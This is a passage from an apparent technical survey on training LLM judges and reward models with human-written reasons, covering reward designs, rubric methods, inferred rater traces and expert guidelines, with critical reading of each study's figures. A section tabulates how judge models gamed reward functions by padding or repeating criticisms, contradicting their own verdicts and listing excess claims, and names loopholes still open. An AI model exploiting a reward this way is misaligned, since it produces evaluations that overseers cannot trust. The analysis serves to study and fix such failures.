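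Judges trained with the bonus on the critiqued pairs and an ordinary outcome reward on the rest did worse than judges trained without the critiques. The researchers blame conflicting signals. These judges were only about two points below the ones with an updated MetaRM and still better than the untrained models, so the researchers' description of the result as "catastrophic" seems too strong. Li and colleagues later tried a similar split with their own method and found no such harm. Their judges scored 1.3 points above outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B and 0.1 below it on Gemma3-12B.

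In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven tests when trained with the bonus and 61.6% when trained the same way without it. The study reports the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The bonus helped on all seven tests, which is encouraging because the human critiques came from only one of the 13 training datasets.

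It also changed how the judge wrote. On the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. It used words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

### Making the reward depend on the reasons

Under RM-NLHF, a judge that picks reply A for its length still earns 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead multiply the outcome reward by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing:

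$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times AP$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $AP$ is *average precision*, a measure from research on search engines that takes account of order. The judge lists its reasons from most to least important, and another model matches them one to one with the human atomic reasons:

$$AP = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

$H$ is the number of human reasons. $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's reason at rank $k$ matches a human reason and 0 otherwise. $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match a human reason.

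Suppose the raters gave four reasons, and the judge listed three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 4. At rank 1, its only reason so far matches, so $P_1$ is 1. At rank 3, two of three match (0.67), and at rank 4, three of four match (0.75). The sum is 2.42, and dividing by 4 gives an average precision of 0.60. If the judge had first listed two reasons that no rater gave, then the same three at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the terms would be 0.33, 0.50 and 0.60, and the score would be 0.36. Both lists include three of the four human reasons, but the first receives about two-thirds more reward.

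Because of the multiplication, a judge that picks the right reply for a valid reason that no rater wrote down gets 0, the same as if it had picked the wrong reply. RM-NLHF always gives some credit for a right verdict. None of the four studies compares the two designs with everything else held equal.

The researchers split HelpSteer3's rationales into atomic reasons, then used them to train two versions of Qwen3, with 14 and 30 billion parameters. They tested both models on RM-Bench, whose responses contain subtle errors and misleading differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

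| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, outcome only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion, outcome × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion, outcome only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| 30 billion, outcome × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These are the largest gains in any of the four studies, and the comparison is fair because only the reward differed. Code scores rose on both tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge had learned to work through a program's logic, as raters who are software engineers would have done.

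Rationale consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing. So the training prevented the decline that training on verdicts alone had caused on creative writing, but it taught the judge little about what other raters notice in another kind of text. Some of the gain on HelpSteer3 probably comes from the judge learning what that dataset's raters tended to write under their rulebook. One-sided praise fell from 18% of reasons before training to 0.05%.

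### Learning a checklist from critiques

A single score for a whole critique doesn't show the judge which point it missed. Li and colleagues published a method in October 2026, EnGRICH, that turns human critiques into a checklist for each pair. They used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had critiques. It works as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, acts as a teacher. It rewrites each human critique as a *rubric*, a short list of points that a good critique of that pair should make.
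2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two responses, without seeing a human critique or a label.
3. Another small model, the verifier, learns from the teacher to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique.
4. In the main training, the rubric generator writes rubrics for all 60,000 pairs. The judge writes eight critiques of each pair, and the verifier marks them.
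5. If all eight critiques pick the wrong response, the judge gets one of them back with the rubric and the marks, but not the right answer. If its second attempt is right, it replaces the first.
6. The rubric generator keeps learning. Training favors rubrics that give higher marks to critiques with the right verdict and, for pairs with a human critique, rubrics that rank the judge's critiques as the human-based rubric would.

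The score for a critique is *Keypoint-F1*. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, it is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

For example, a rubric for the ibuprofen replies might have five points. A critique makes three of them correctly, omits the curt tone of reply B, and wrongly states that reply A never mentions blood pressure. It scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If it had omitted blood pressure too, rather than getting it wrong, it would have scored 6 / 8, or 0.75. An error therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, which is sensible for a judge whose critiques people may act on.

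The reward is $1 + \lambda q$ for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the critique above earns 1.33. Because $q$ can't be negative, any right verdict earns at least one point more than any wrong one. The researchers give credit for good reasons only when the verdict is right, because otherwise a judge might learn to treat giving reasons and reaching a verdict as separate tasks.

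The second attempts in step 5 address the opposite problem, in which every critique in a group is wrong. All the rewards are then 0, so the judge learns nothing from what may be its hardest pairs. A rubric that mentions the drug interaction can help the judge write a critique that favors the right reply. Training then makes the judge more likely to write that critique when it sees the pair without any hints.

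EnGRICH improves the critiques, but they still differ a lot from the raters'. On HelpSteer3, 28% of the correct verdicts from the Qwen3-4B judge came with a critique that missed the raters' core arguments, compared with 34% without the Keypoint-F1 reward. For Gemma3-12B, the figures were 17% and 26%. In a stricter comparison of every point in the judges' and raters' critiques, the F1 scores were only about 0.18 and 0.19 for the two judges.

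### Rewarding the differences that matter

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *RIGHTDIFF* that a preference often depends on one or two differences between the responses, so their judge first lists the differences and marks each one as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into a rubric, compares the responses on each criterion, and gives a verdict. In the ibuprofen example, the judge should mark the claim about the interaction as material and the word count as immaterial.

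Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-parameter model, generated most of the examples the evaluator learns from. It went through the same stages for about 109,000 pairs without seeing the labels. While writing the rubric, it could see the prompt and its own list of differences but not the responses, which made it harder to invent a criterion to suit a response it already favored. The researchers discarded every example whose verdict disagreed with the dataset's label or whose quotations did not appear in the responses.

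After imitating 50,000 of these examples, the judge trained by reinforcement on 5,000 pairs that it got right in two to six of eight attempts, and so found neither easy nor hopeless. The reward is again a product:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{K} \sum s$$

$K$ is the number of pieces of reference evidence for the pair. The sum adds up the matching scores, each between 0 and 1, for only the judge's first $K$ claims. Suppose the reference for the ibuprofen pair has three pieces of evidence and the judge makes five claims. If the first three claims score 1, 0.75 and 0, the reward for a right verdict is 1.75 / 3, or 0.58, and the last two claims don't affect it.

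The table shows how Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on an 8-billion-parameter model. A correct verdict counts as "right for the wrong reasons" if the judge's evidence did not match the reference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reasons | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then outcome reward only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
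| Then reasons and outcome added | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Then the product, with no limit on claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| Then the product, without one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Then the full reward | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy on the easier RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style is misleading, and it nearly doubled the share of verdicts with the wrong reasons. This agrees with the findings of Wang, Liu and colleagues. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them also did worse, because a judge could then be rewarded for plausible comments about a pair it got wrong.

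Chen and colleagues claim that their judge beats all open reward models and the leading commercial judges. But the commercial judges they compared it with date from 2024, and its score of 76.1% on RM-Bench is well below the 87.1% that Wang, Liu and colleagues had reported in February with a larger model. The table is much better evidence that the reward is well designed than that the finished judge is good.

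The method also builds in a judgment about which reasons are good. The instructions say that style, length and decorative formatting don't matter unless the prompt asks for them or the content is otherwise identical. That suits a medical chatbot, but if half of a chatbot's users prefer short answers, a judge trained this way will attribute their choices to something other than length.

### How judges gamed the reward

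Any reward for good reasons also rewards text that merely passes for good reasons. The researchers found that models exploited several versions of these rewards:

| Reward | What the model did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of human arguments | Wrote far too many criticisms | Use F1, which also counts precision |
| F1, over a long training run | Repeated the same criticism again and again | Give repetitive critiques a score of 0 |
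| Reasons alone, without the verdict | Gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons | Multiply by correctness |
| Matching without a limit on claims | Listed 8.1 differences per pair, up from 3.2 | Count only as many claims as the reference has |
| Matching that lets one claim count several times | Used broad statements that fitted several points | Match one to one |

Wang, Wang and colleagues found the first two problems, Wang, Liu and colleagues the third, and Chen and colleagues the last two. Chen and colleagues also tell the matching model to check every claim against the two responses and give no credit for false ones. Otherwise a judge could learn which faults usually appear in the references and claim to find them every time.

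Some loopholes remain. Average precision doesn't penalize anything after the last match, so a judge can add 20 more guesses to the end of its list without lowering its reward, and any lucky match raises it. Keypoint-F1 counts only the points on the rubric, so a critique that covers all five rubric points and then invents three faults still gets a full score. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, which suggests that its judges had not learned to pad them.

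RightDiff might also have produced repeated criticisms with more training. Its reinforcement stage lasted just 200 steps, and the repetition in RM-NLHF appeared only in the later stages of a long run. Someone who plans a longer run should regularly read a sample of critiques and check whether they are getting longer, or whether the reward for reasons is rising while accuracy falls. Both happened in RM-NLHF before the scoring was fixed.

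### The methods in one test

Each group chose its own models and data to test its method, so the gains above can't be ranked. Li and colleagues come closest to a common test, because they trained the same two models with several of the methods. Their comparison includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. For DPO, they paired the model's own critiques that reached the right verdict with ones that reached the wrong verdict.

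| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41% | 65.20% |
| DPO | 65.83% | 66.86% |
| Outcome reward only | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Outcome × rationale consistency | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

Chance alone could easily move one of these averages by half a point, by a rough calculation from the sizes of the seven tests. So the small differences between outcome-only training, RM-NLHF and rationale consistency on Qwen3-4B are not evidence that one is better than another. On Gemma3-12B, the two older methods that use human reasons, RM-NLHF and rationale consistency, scored slightly below outcome-only training. Only EnGRICH clearly beat outcome-only training, by about three points on both models.

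The test is unfair to rationale consistency. It needs human reasons for every pair, so it trained on only 12,000 pairs, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. Each method made one pass through its data, which gave rationale consistency about 190 training steps and outcome-only training more than 900. Rationale consistency still nearly tied on Qwen3-4B. This might mean that reasons make each pair several times more useful, or that outcome-only training gets most of its benefit from the first 190 steps. An outcome-only run on the same 12,000 pairs would show which, but the comparison doesn't include one.

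Wang, Liu and colleagues did give both rewards the same data and found gains of 4 to 6 points on average. Their models were also larger. A small model may not be able to check a program or a historical claim, no matter how much training rewards it for doing so. If so, human reasons would help larger models more. Neither study tests this directly.

Researchers also commonly tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Li and colleagues rebuilt the older methods from their descriptions and ran them with shared settings, which is reasonable but may not suit every method. RM-NLHF gained 1.9 points over outcome-only training when its creators tested it, but between −0.2 and 0.3 points in Li and colleagues' tests. EnGRICH isn't the best judge available at this size. UniRRM-14B, a public model slightly larger than Gemma3-12B, averaged 71.15% on the same tests, although its training data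 was different.

### Effects on the chatbots trained afterwards

A better score on preference pairs matters only if it leads to better chatbots. Li and colleagues used their Gemma3-12B judges to train a small chatbot for 100 steps. They then tested the chatbot on IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, and on two sets of open-ended prompts.

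| Test | Before training | Outcome-only judge | Outcome × rationale consistency judge | RM-NLHF judge | EnGRICH judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.8% | 83.7% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.6% | 40.5% | 40.2% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 15.2% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 21.4% |

The order is similar to that of the judges. Only EnGRICH's judge made the chatbot better at following instructions, while the others made it slightly worse.

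The other studies also report better chatbots. A chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing with the judge from Wang, Liu and colleagues, and 62.0% with a judge trained on verdicts alone. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative prompts often contain small requirements, such as a word limit or an element the story must include, which a judge has to check one by one.

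A chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons against one trained with an outcome-only judge and lost 39%. Its lead varied among the four language models that judged the comparisons, from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro to about 5 with Qwen3-Max. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain its wins.

Chen and colleagues used their judge to choose examples for DPO. The resulting chatbot averaged 48.7% on three measures, up from 40.3% before training. When the best existing reward model they tried chose the examples instead, the chatbot averaged 47.1%.

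Language models judged all of the open-ended comparisons. If those models favor the same kinds of answers as the trained judges, they will overstate the improvement. Tasks with a definite answer avoid this problem, and RM-NLHF reports the clearest result on such tasks. A model wrote eight programs for each of 164 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. The RM-NLHF judge's picks passed all their tests on 86% of problems. The outcome-only judge's picks passed on 75%, slightly below the model's 77% without any judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran the same test in mathematics, where the gap was much smaller (67.6% against 66.0%).

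### How much comes from the human reasons

In all four methods, the rater's reasons reach the judge through a language model, and some of the gain may come from that model's own knowledge. In RM-NLHF, GPT-5-mini only compares two critiques and outputs yes or no, so little of its knowledge can reach the judge. EnGRICH's teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, has far more influence because it writes every rubric that the generator first learns from. If a rater's critique is terse, the teacher may add details that the rater never mentioned.

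To test how much the critiques helped, Li and colleagues trained with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of them, while keeping all 60,000 pairs and labels. The judge's accuracy, the quality of its critiques, and the correctness of the rubrics all improved as the number rose, and 3,000 critiques were enough to see a benefit. The verifier hardly improved, seemingly because the model could already check whether a critique makes a given point. The critiques helped it learn which points to look for.

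This is good evidence that the critiques and the teacher together add something that labels don't. It doesn't show how much each contributes, because the teacher's rubrics come from the critiques. With 0 critiques, the rubric generator and the verifier both start as untrained models, so removing the critiques also removes the teacher's contribution.

The researchers removed one part of EnGRICH at a time, which helps to narrow this down. The figures are averages over the same seven tests as before.

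| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.22% | 70.32% |
| No second attempts | 68.26% | 69.29% |
| Rubric scores and second attempts only on critiqued pairs | 67.19% | 67.36% |
| No reward from Keypoint-F1 | 66.94% | 68.15% |
| Rubric generator frozen before the main training | 66.24% | 66.68% |
| Outcome reward only | 65.93% | 67.44% |

The version with the frozen generator had everything the raters and the teacher contributed at the start, but did only about as well as outcome-only training. Letting the generator keep learning added 3.0 points on one model and 3.6 on the other. For four-fifths of the pairs, this further learning used only preference labels. A good part of EnGRICH's advantage may therefore come from using labels more effectively, with the human critiques as a starting point. The experiment that varied the number of critiques suggests that the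 starting point matters, since more critiques gave better judges with the same labels.

RightDiff is evidence that reasons written by a model can also help train evaluators. Its full reward beat outcome-only training by 2.5 points on average, about the same gain as EnGRICH's, and raters contributed only the labels used to choose which of the teacher's examples to keep. Chen and colleagues also report that their judge recovered 80% of the reasons behind human preferences on HelpSteer3, compared with 54% after outcome-only training. But another Qwen model had rewritten those human reasons in RightDiff's format of differences and criteria, so the 80% partly measures how well one Qwen model agrees with another. It isn't comparable with the 0.37 that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured.

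A direct test would take little extra work: the teacher could write rubrics for the same 12,000 pairs without the human critiques, with the rest of the training unchanged. If the resulting judge were equally good, the raters' reasons would have added nothing beyond their labels, and any drop in quality would show how much they added. Writing 12,000 critiques at two minutes each takes 400 hours, so a project would do well to run this test on its first 3,000 before paying for the rest.

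## Filling in missing rationales and writing guidelines from them

MetaRM and EnGRICH can extend a few thousand human critiques to a larger dataset, but most datasets have labels and no critiques, and the raters are usually no longer available to give their reasons. A project can have a language model guess the missing reasons. It can also ask people for their reasons once and turn these into guidelines that a judge applies to all the data.

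### Guessing the reasoning behind a rating

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, infer what they call *thinking traces*, the step-by-step reasoning behind a rating. They do it as follows:

1. A reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b) reads an item and the *codebook*, the guidelines that the human raters followed. It reasons its way to a rating, 16 separate times.
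2. The researchers discard the attempts whose rating differs from the human one and keep the first that matches.
3. They train a small judge to produce the trace and then the rating. For large commercial models, which they can't retrain, they use many traces to write a clearer codebook.

In one trace, the model describes a short story's imagery as vivid but its scene changes as jarring, and rates the story 2 out of 5 for engagement.

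The researchers tested the method on five datasets: short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations, and chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge and people rank items identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The table uses traces from DeepSeek-R1. The last two columns are averages for Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

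| What people rated | Small judge, before training | Trained on ratings only | Trained on traces and ratings | Large models, old codebook | Large models, new codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, complexity | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Stories, engagement | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Essays | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
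| Summaries, fluency | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Translations | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot, correctness | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot, helpfulness | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The small judge's gain is smaller than Zhang and colleagues' figure of 42.6% suggests. Ignoring ties, the share of item pairs it put in the same order as people rose from about 60% to about 64%. With the new codebook, the large models' share rose from about 66% to 68%.

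The comparison with ratings-only training isn't quite fair. The small judge had learned to reason before answering, and training it on bare ratings stopped it from doing so. Some of the difference may therefore come from whether the judge reasons before answering, regardless of what the reasoning contains. The ratings-only judge also learned all the tasks together, while the others learned one task at a time.

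Training on traces made the small judge almost useless at ranking engagement. The researchers suspect there were too few good examples. Chance may also have contributed, since a second small model barely changed on the same task (0.31 to 0.29).

### A scoring rule before and after

A language model writes the new codebook by first summarizing ten traces for each rating level into step-by-step instructions. It then pulls short criticisms out of 50 traces per level, and software groups similar ones and picks the most typical. The model uses these to rewrite the description of each level.

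The old codebook described a story with a complexity rating of 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new one describes it as having "few elements that are underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". People had given one story a 2, while Claude gave it a 1. DeepSeek gave it a 3 because it counted the story's surreal, disjointed events as complexity. With the new codebook, both models gave it a 2.

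The new rule is clearer, but it also changes what the rating measures. A disconnected story can be very complex, and this dataset already had a separate rating for coherence. Perhaps the human raters did give disconnected stories lower complexity scores, in which case the new rule describes their habits better than the old one did. Someone who wants to measure complexity alone would consider that habit a mistake, and the new codebook would turn it into a rule. The full codebook printed for complexity also contains an instruction to rate only engagement, apparently a mix-up, so a person should read such a codebook before anyone uses it.

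Average agreement among the four large models also rose, from 0.58 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On engagement it fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and Zhang and colleagues think this might mean that the models had shared a bias and lost some of it. That is possible, but if a rise counts as success and a fall as the removal of bias, no result could count against the codebook.

### Whether a matching rating means matching reasons

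In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues call the traces "high-fidelity proxies" for the reasoning of human judges. They never compared the traces with reasons given by human judges, and earlier in the paper they say that testing the traces' validity is outside its scope. They argue that a model that reaches the human rating is more likely, though not certain, to have reasoned as the human did.

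Allowing sixteen attempts makes this a weak filter. On a five-point scale, a model that rated at random would match the human rating at least once 97% of the time. A rating that the model gives in only one attempt out of ten would still appear at least once 81% of the time. In that case, the method would keep an unusual trace and discard the reasoning that the model normally follows. The human rating is also often an average or median of several people's ratings, so the trace may not resemble any one rater's reasoning.

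The earlier studies of judges found many right verdicts with the wrong reasons, and the same happens with moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short scenarios and, for most of them, pick their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label 88% to 89% of the time. In one scenario, someone who should pay at a toll booth refuses, giving the excuse "I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, so a filter based on labels would have kept all of the models' answers. But two of the three people called the excuse irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

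People in that study also differed a lot from one another. When they chose the moral principles behind their judgments of excuses, two people's choices overlapped by 0.27 on average (1 means identical choices), only slightly more than the 0.24 between a person and a model. But the leading models overlapped by 0.48 with each other, so several models producing the same trace is poor evidence that a person would.

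*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) offers limited evidence about the filter. Seven models scored 30 emails written by American students learning Chinese, and software compared the models' reasons with one rater's. For six of the seven models, the reasons were on average closer to the rater's when the two scores differed by a point than when they matched. The paper's discussion states the opposite, but its tables contradict this. The differences are probably noise, since one of the six averages rests on a single email, but the results don't suggest that requiring an exact score match selects better reasons.

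*HEART* (2026) reports a more encouraging figure. When people and models preferred the same reply to someone in distress, they also mentioned or omitted the same themes 68% of the time. An unknown share of those matches were themes that neither side mentioned. If each side mentioned a theme in a random fifth of its rationales, they would match 68% of the time by chance.

People and models can also react differently to the same argument. When Palta and colleagues tested their arguments on both, an argument for a correct answer lowered people's ratings but raised the models'. The reasoning that leads a model to a rating therefore might not lead a person to the same one.

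Inferred reasons can still be useful. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had models predict how 100 people would split over the meaning of a sentence pair. GPT-4o's error fell from 0.265 to 0.187 when it was given four people's labels and explanations, and to 0.192 when model-written explanations replaced the human ones. With model-written explanations but no human labels, the error was 0.252, so the labels probably accounted for much of the improvement.

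Zhang and colleagues' own results also suggest that a trace can help without being faithful. In one experiment, they gave the model the human rating and asked it to rationalize that rating. They kept the justifications that let another model infer the rating. Codebooks based on these justifications did about as well as the usual ones for chatbot correctness (0.38 against 0.37), and somewhat worse for summaries (0.17 against 0.19) and story engagement (0.33 against 0.38).

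### Testing inferred reasons against real ones

To test whether inferred traces match raters' actual reasons, researchers could ask raters to write down their reasons before seeing any trace. They would then infer traces from the ratings alone and measure each trace's rationale consistency with the human reasons. If the kept traces don't score higher than the discarded ones, the filter adds nothing. As with judges, the score for a second rater's reasons would be a realistic target. Researchers could also score traces written for a different item with the same rating, to see how much of the overlap comes from stock phrases. A rough version of the test needs no new raters, because HelpSteer2-Preference has written reasons for choices between the same chatbot responses that Zhang and colleagues used.

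*LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a precaution that takes less work. The paper used a model to highlight passages in two datasets that had no highlights. It first compared the model's highlights with human ones on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. It then used 30 hand-prepared examples for each new dataset to guide the model, and kept the highlights only where the model also got the label right.

For future projects, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing raters several traces that fit their rating and letting them pick the one closest to their own reasoning. This would be much quicker than writing a reason, but raters could choose only from model-generated reasons, and Wu's experiment with swapped replies suggests that people will accept a justification that isn't theirs. If raters wrote a few words about their reasons before seeing the traces, the project could compare those words with the trace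 they picked.

### When training on rationales hurts

Even accurate rationales can make a model worse. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), Shi, Bian and colleagues collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as identifying a writer's stance. A commercial model, given the correct labels, wrote about 250,000 rationales. The researchers then trained models of several sizes in five ways. The table shows average scores on five tasks.

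| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| The same, with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method, called Align, beat training on labels alone at every size. Ordinary training averages the loss over every token (a word or part of one). If a label takes one token and its rationale takes 99, the label gets 1% of the weight, and the model mostly learns to write rationales. Align calculates separate losses for the label and the rationale, then adds them, so a longer rationale doesn't reduce the label's weight.

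Putting the rationale first had another drawback, because those models also had to reason before answering in the test. In a sample of cases where reasoning led a model to a wrong answer, most errors came from misreading part of the text, not from faulty logic. These tasks often depend on one key phrase, and a small model that discusses the whole passage has more chances to misread something.

Rationales helped more on tasks that the models had not trained on. On unseen reading-comprehension tasks, the smallest model scored 28.2 after training on labels and 39.4 with Align. The 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 80.8 to 81.4.

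Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, kept only rationales that led to the right answer, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Training with these rationales still gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone on 11 of 18 tasks, but it raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets. Harder tasks generally gained more. This may be why traces helped Zhang and colleagues' small judge, which was initially very bad at its tasks. A project whose judge already does well when trained on labels has less to gain, and should train a version without rationales for comparison.

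### Guidelines from a panel of experts

Guidelines can also start from reasons that people really gave. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the company Forum AI describes how it builds judges for AI answers about the news:

1. Senior practitioners review the same AI answers in interviews and explain what they notice and what would change their minds.
2. Staff experts turn the patterns that recur across interviews into written standards, and revise them until outside experts can apply them consistently.
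3. Two other experts label a set of answers independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust an automated judge until it reproduces these labels as well as it can. The standards themselves no longer change, so nobody can redefine a label to suit the judge.

The interviews produced some rules that a simple instruction to "be neutral" would not cover. For example, if a user asks for an argument for one side, the neutral response is to write it rather than refuse.

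Two experts sorted the sources of about 150 citations that the engineers had not used into six types. Their agreement was 0.83 on a chance-corrected measure like kappa, and the judge's F1 score against the final labels was 0.81. For neutrality, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86. The two measures are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether the judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other.

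Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, write standards for source quality from a short task description. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' versions. The researchers conclude that prompt engineering can't replace expert reasoning. But the experts' categories defined a bad source, and the agents saw neither those categories nor any labels. The result shows that a judge does better when it knows the definition it will be tested on. Giving one agent the written standards and another only the labels would help to show what the interviews added.

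The expert-guided judge also did much worse on whole answers, where its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37. Forum AI tested its own product, although its paper argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own.

The approach avoids one problem that Lin and colleagues faced when they tried to imitate individual experts from their stated criteria. Forum AI's judge has to apply a shared standard, which experts can correct when they see it fail. But settling every disagreement removes reasonable differences of opinion. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to record those differences in future.

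### Letting people choose the facts

In a narrower design, people decide what matters and the model only looks for it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz) presents a prototype for questions with long answers. An expert reads anonymous answers in random order and highlights or notes each important piece of information, called a *nugget*. The expert marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have, or avoid. A model may tidy the wording but can't suggest nuggets.

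In Dietz's example about the demand for avocados, the expert highlights a sentence on criminal groups in Mexico and adds a short note. The model turns the highlight and note into a question about how demand has contributed to crime. Before saving the question, the expert can see which answers the model matches to it and reword it if the matches are too broad or too few.

For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could require a warning about blood pressure and list "there is no interaction" as a claim to avoid. The judge would then have little room to reward length, and anyone who disagreed with a score could trace it to a particular nugget. Because the expert acts first, the model's opinion also can't sway the expert's. But each question needs its own nuggets, tone is hard to express as a fact, and an expert who works from existing answers may miss a warning that all of them omit. Dietz reports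 no accuracy results, so the case for the design rests on its logic so far.

### Learning which reasons are good enough

A large platform can collect many reasons from ordinary users, but most are poor. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a pop-up that asked viewers of live streams what they liked or disliked. The pop-up collected 1.92 million answers between February and August 2026, and the company kept 9.8% of them. It kept 24% of the complaints but only 7% of the positive answers.

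For the filtering, the company trained evaluators on rationales that experts had scored from 1 to 4, overall and for six qualities, such as being specific and fitting the stream. An untrained small model's overall score differed from the experts' by 0.58 points on average. Training reduced this to 0.35. Using a separate evaluator for each quality reduced it to 0.29, and adding a final reviewer to weigh their reports reduced it to 0.20. Experts differed from one another by 0.12. In the reviewer's score, fluent writing can't make up for a serious fault, such as a claim that the stream contradicts.

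The company then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the surviving reasons to predict why viewers would like or dislike 10 million streamers, most of whom had no viewer answers. On streamers it had not seen, its text had a similarity of 0.82 to a real viewer's answer, compared with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Through the Judge's Eyes* lacks this kind of check. Some of the model's advantage, though, may come from learning how viewers phrase things. An evaluator also scored its text higher for quality, but that evaluator had helped to choose the model's training examples.

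In live tests on 1% of traffic, adding the predicted likes to the recommendation system raised watch time by 0.99%, and adding the predicted dislikes cut clicks on the "dislike" button by 8.16%. The company didn't run the same test with reasons from an untrained model, so it's unclear how much the viewers' own words contributed.

### Comparing the options

| | Reasons written by raters | Reasons inferred from labels | Guidelines drawn from people's reasons |
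|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rater time on every item | Computing, with no rater time | Many hours of expert time at the start, and again for each new field |
| Fidelity | The rater's own account, which may miss the real cause | Largely untested, since only the label comes from a person | A shared standard, which may not explain any one person's choice |
| Best use | Studying disagreement and testing judges | Getting more out of old datasets and drafting codebooks | Scoring many answers by criteria that people can inspect |

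A project with 10,000 old labels could check inferred reasons by having new raters label 200 of the items and explain their choices, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. If the inferred reasons include most of what these raters wrote, the project can use them for the remaining items with some confidence. If they don't, they may still improve a judge's accuracy, but the project shouldn't present them as the raters' reasons. The items on which the two sets of reasons differ most would be useful to an expert writing the guidelines.

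## Training models to act as a particular rater, user or character

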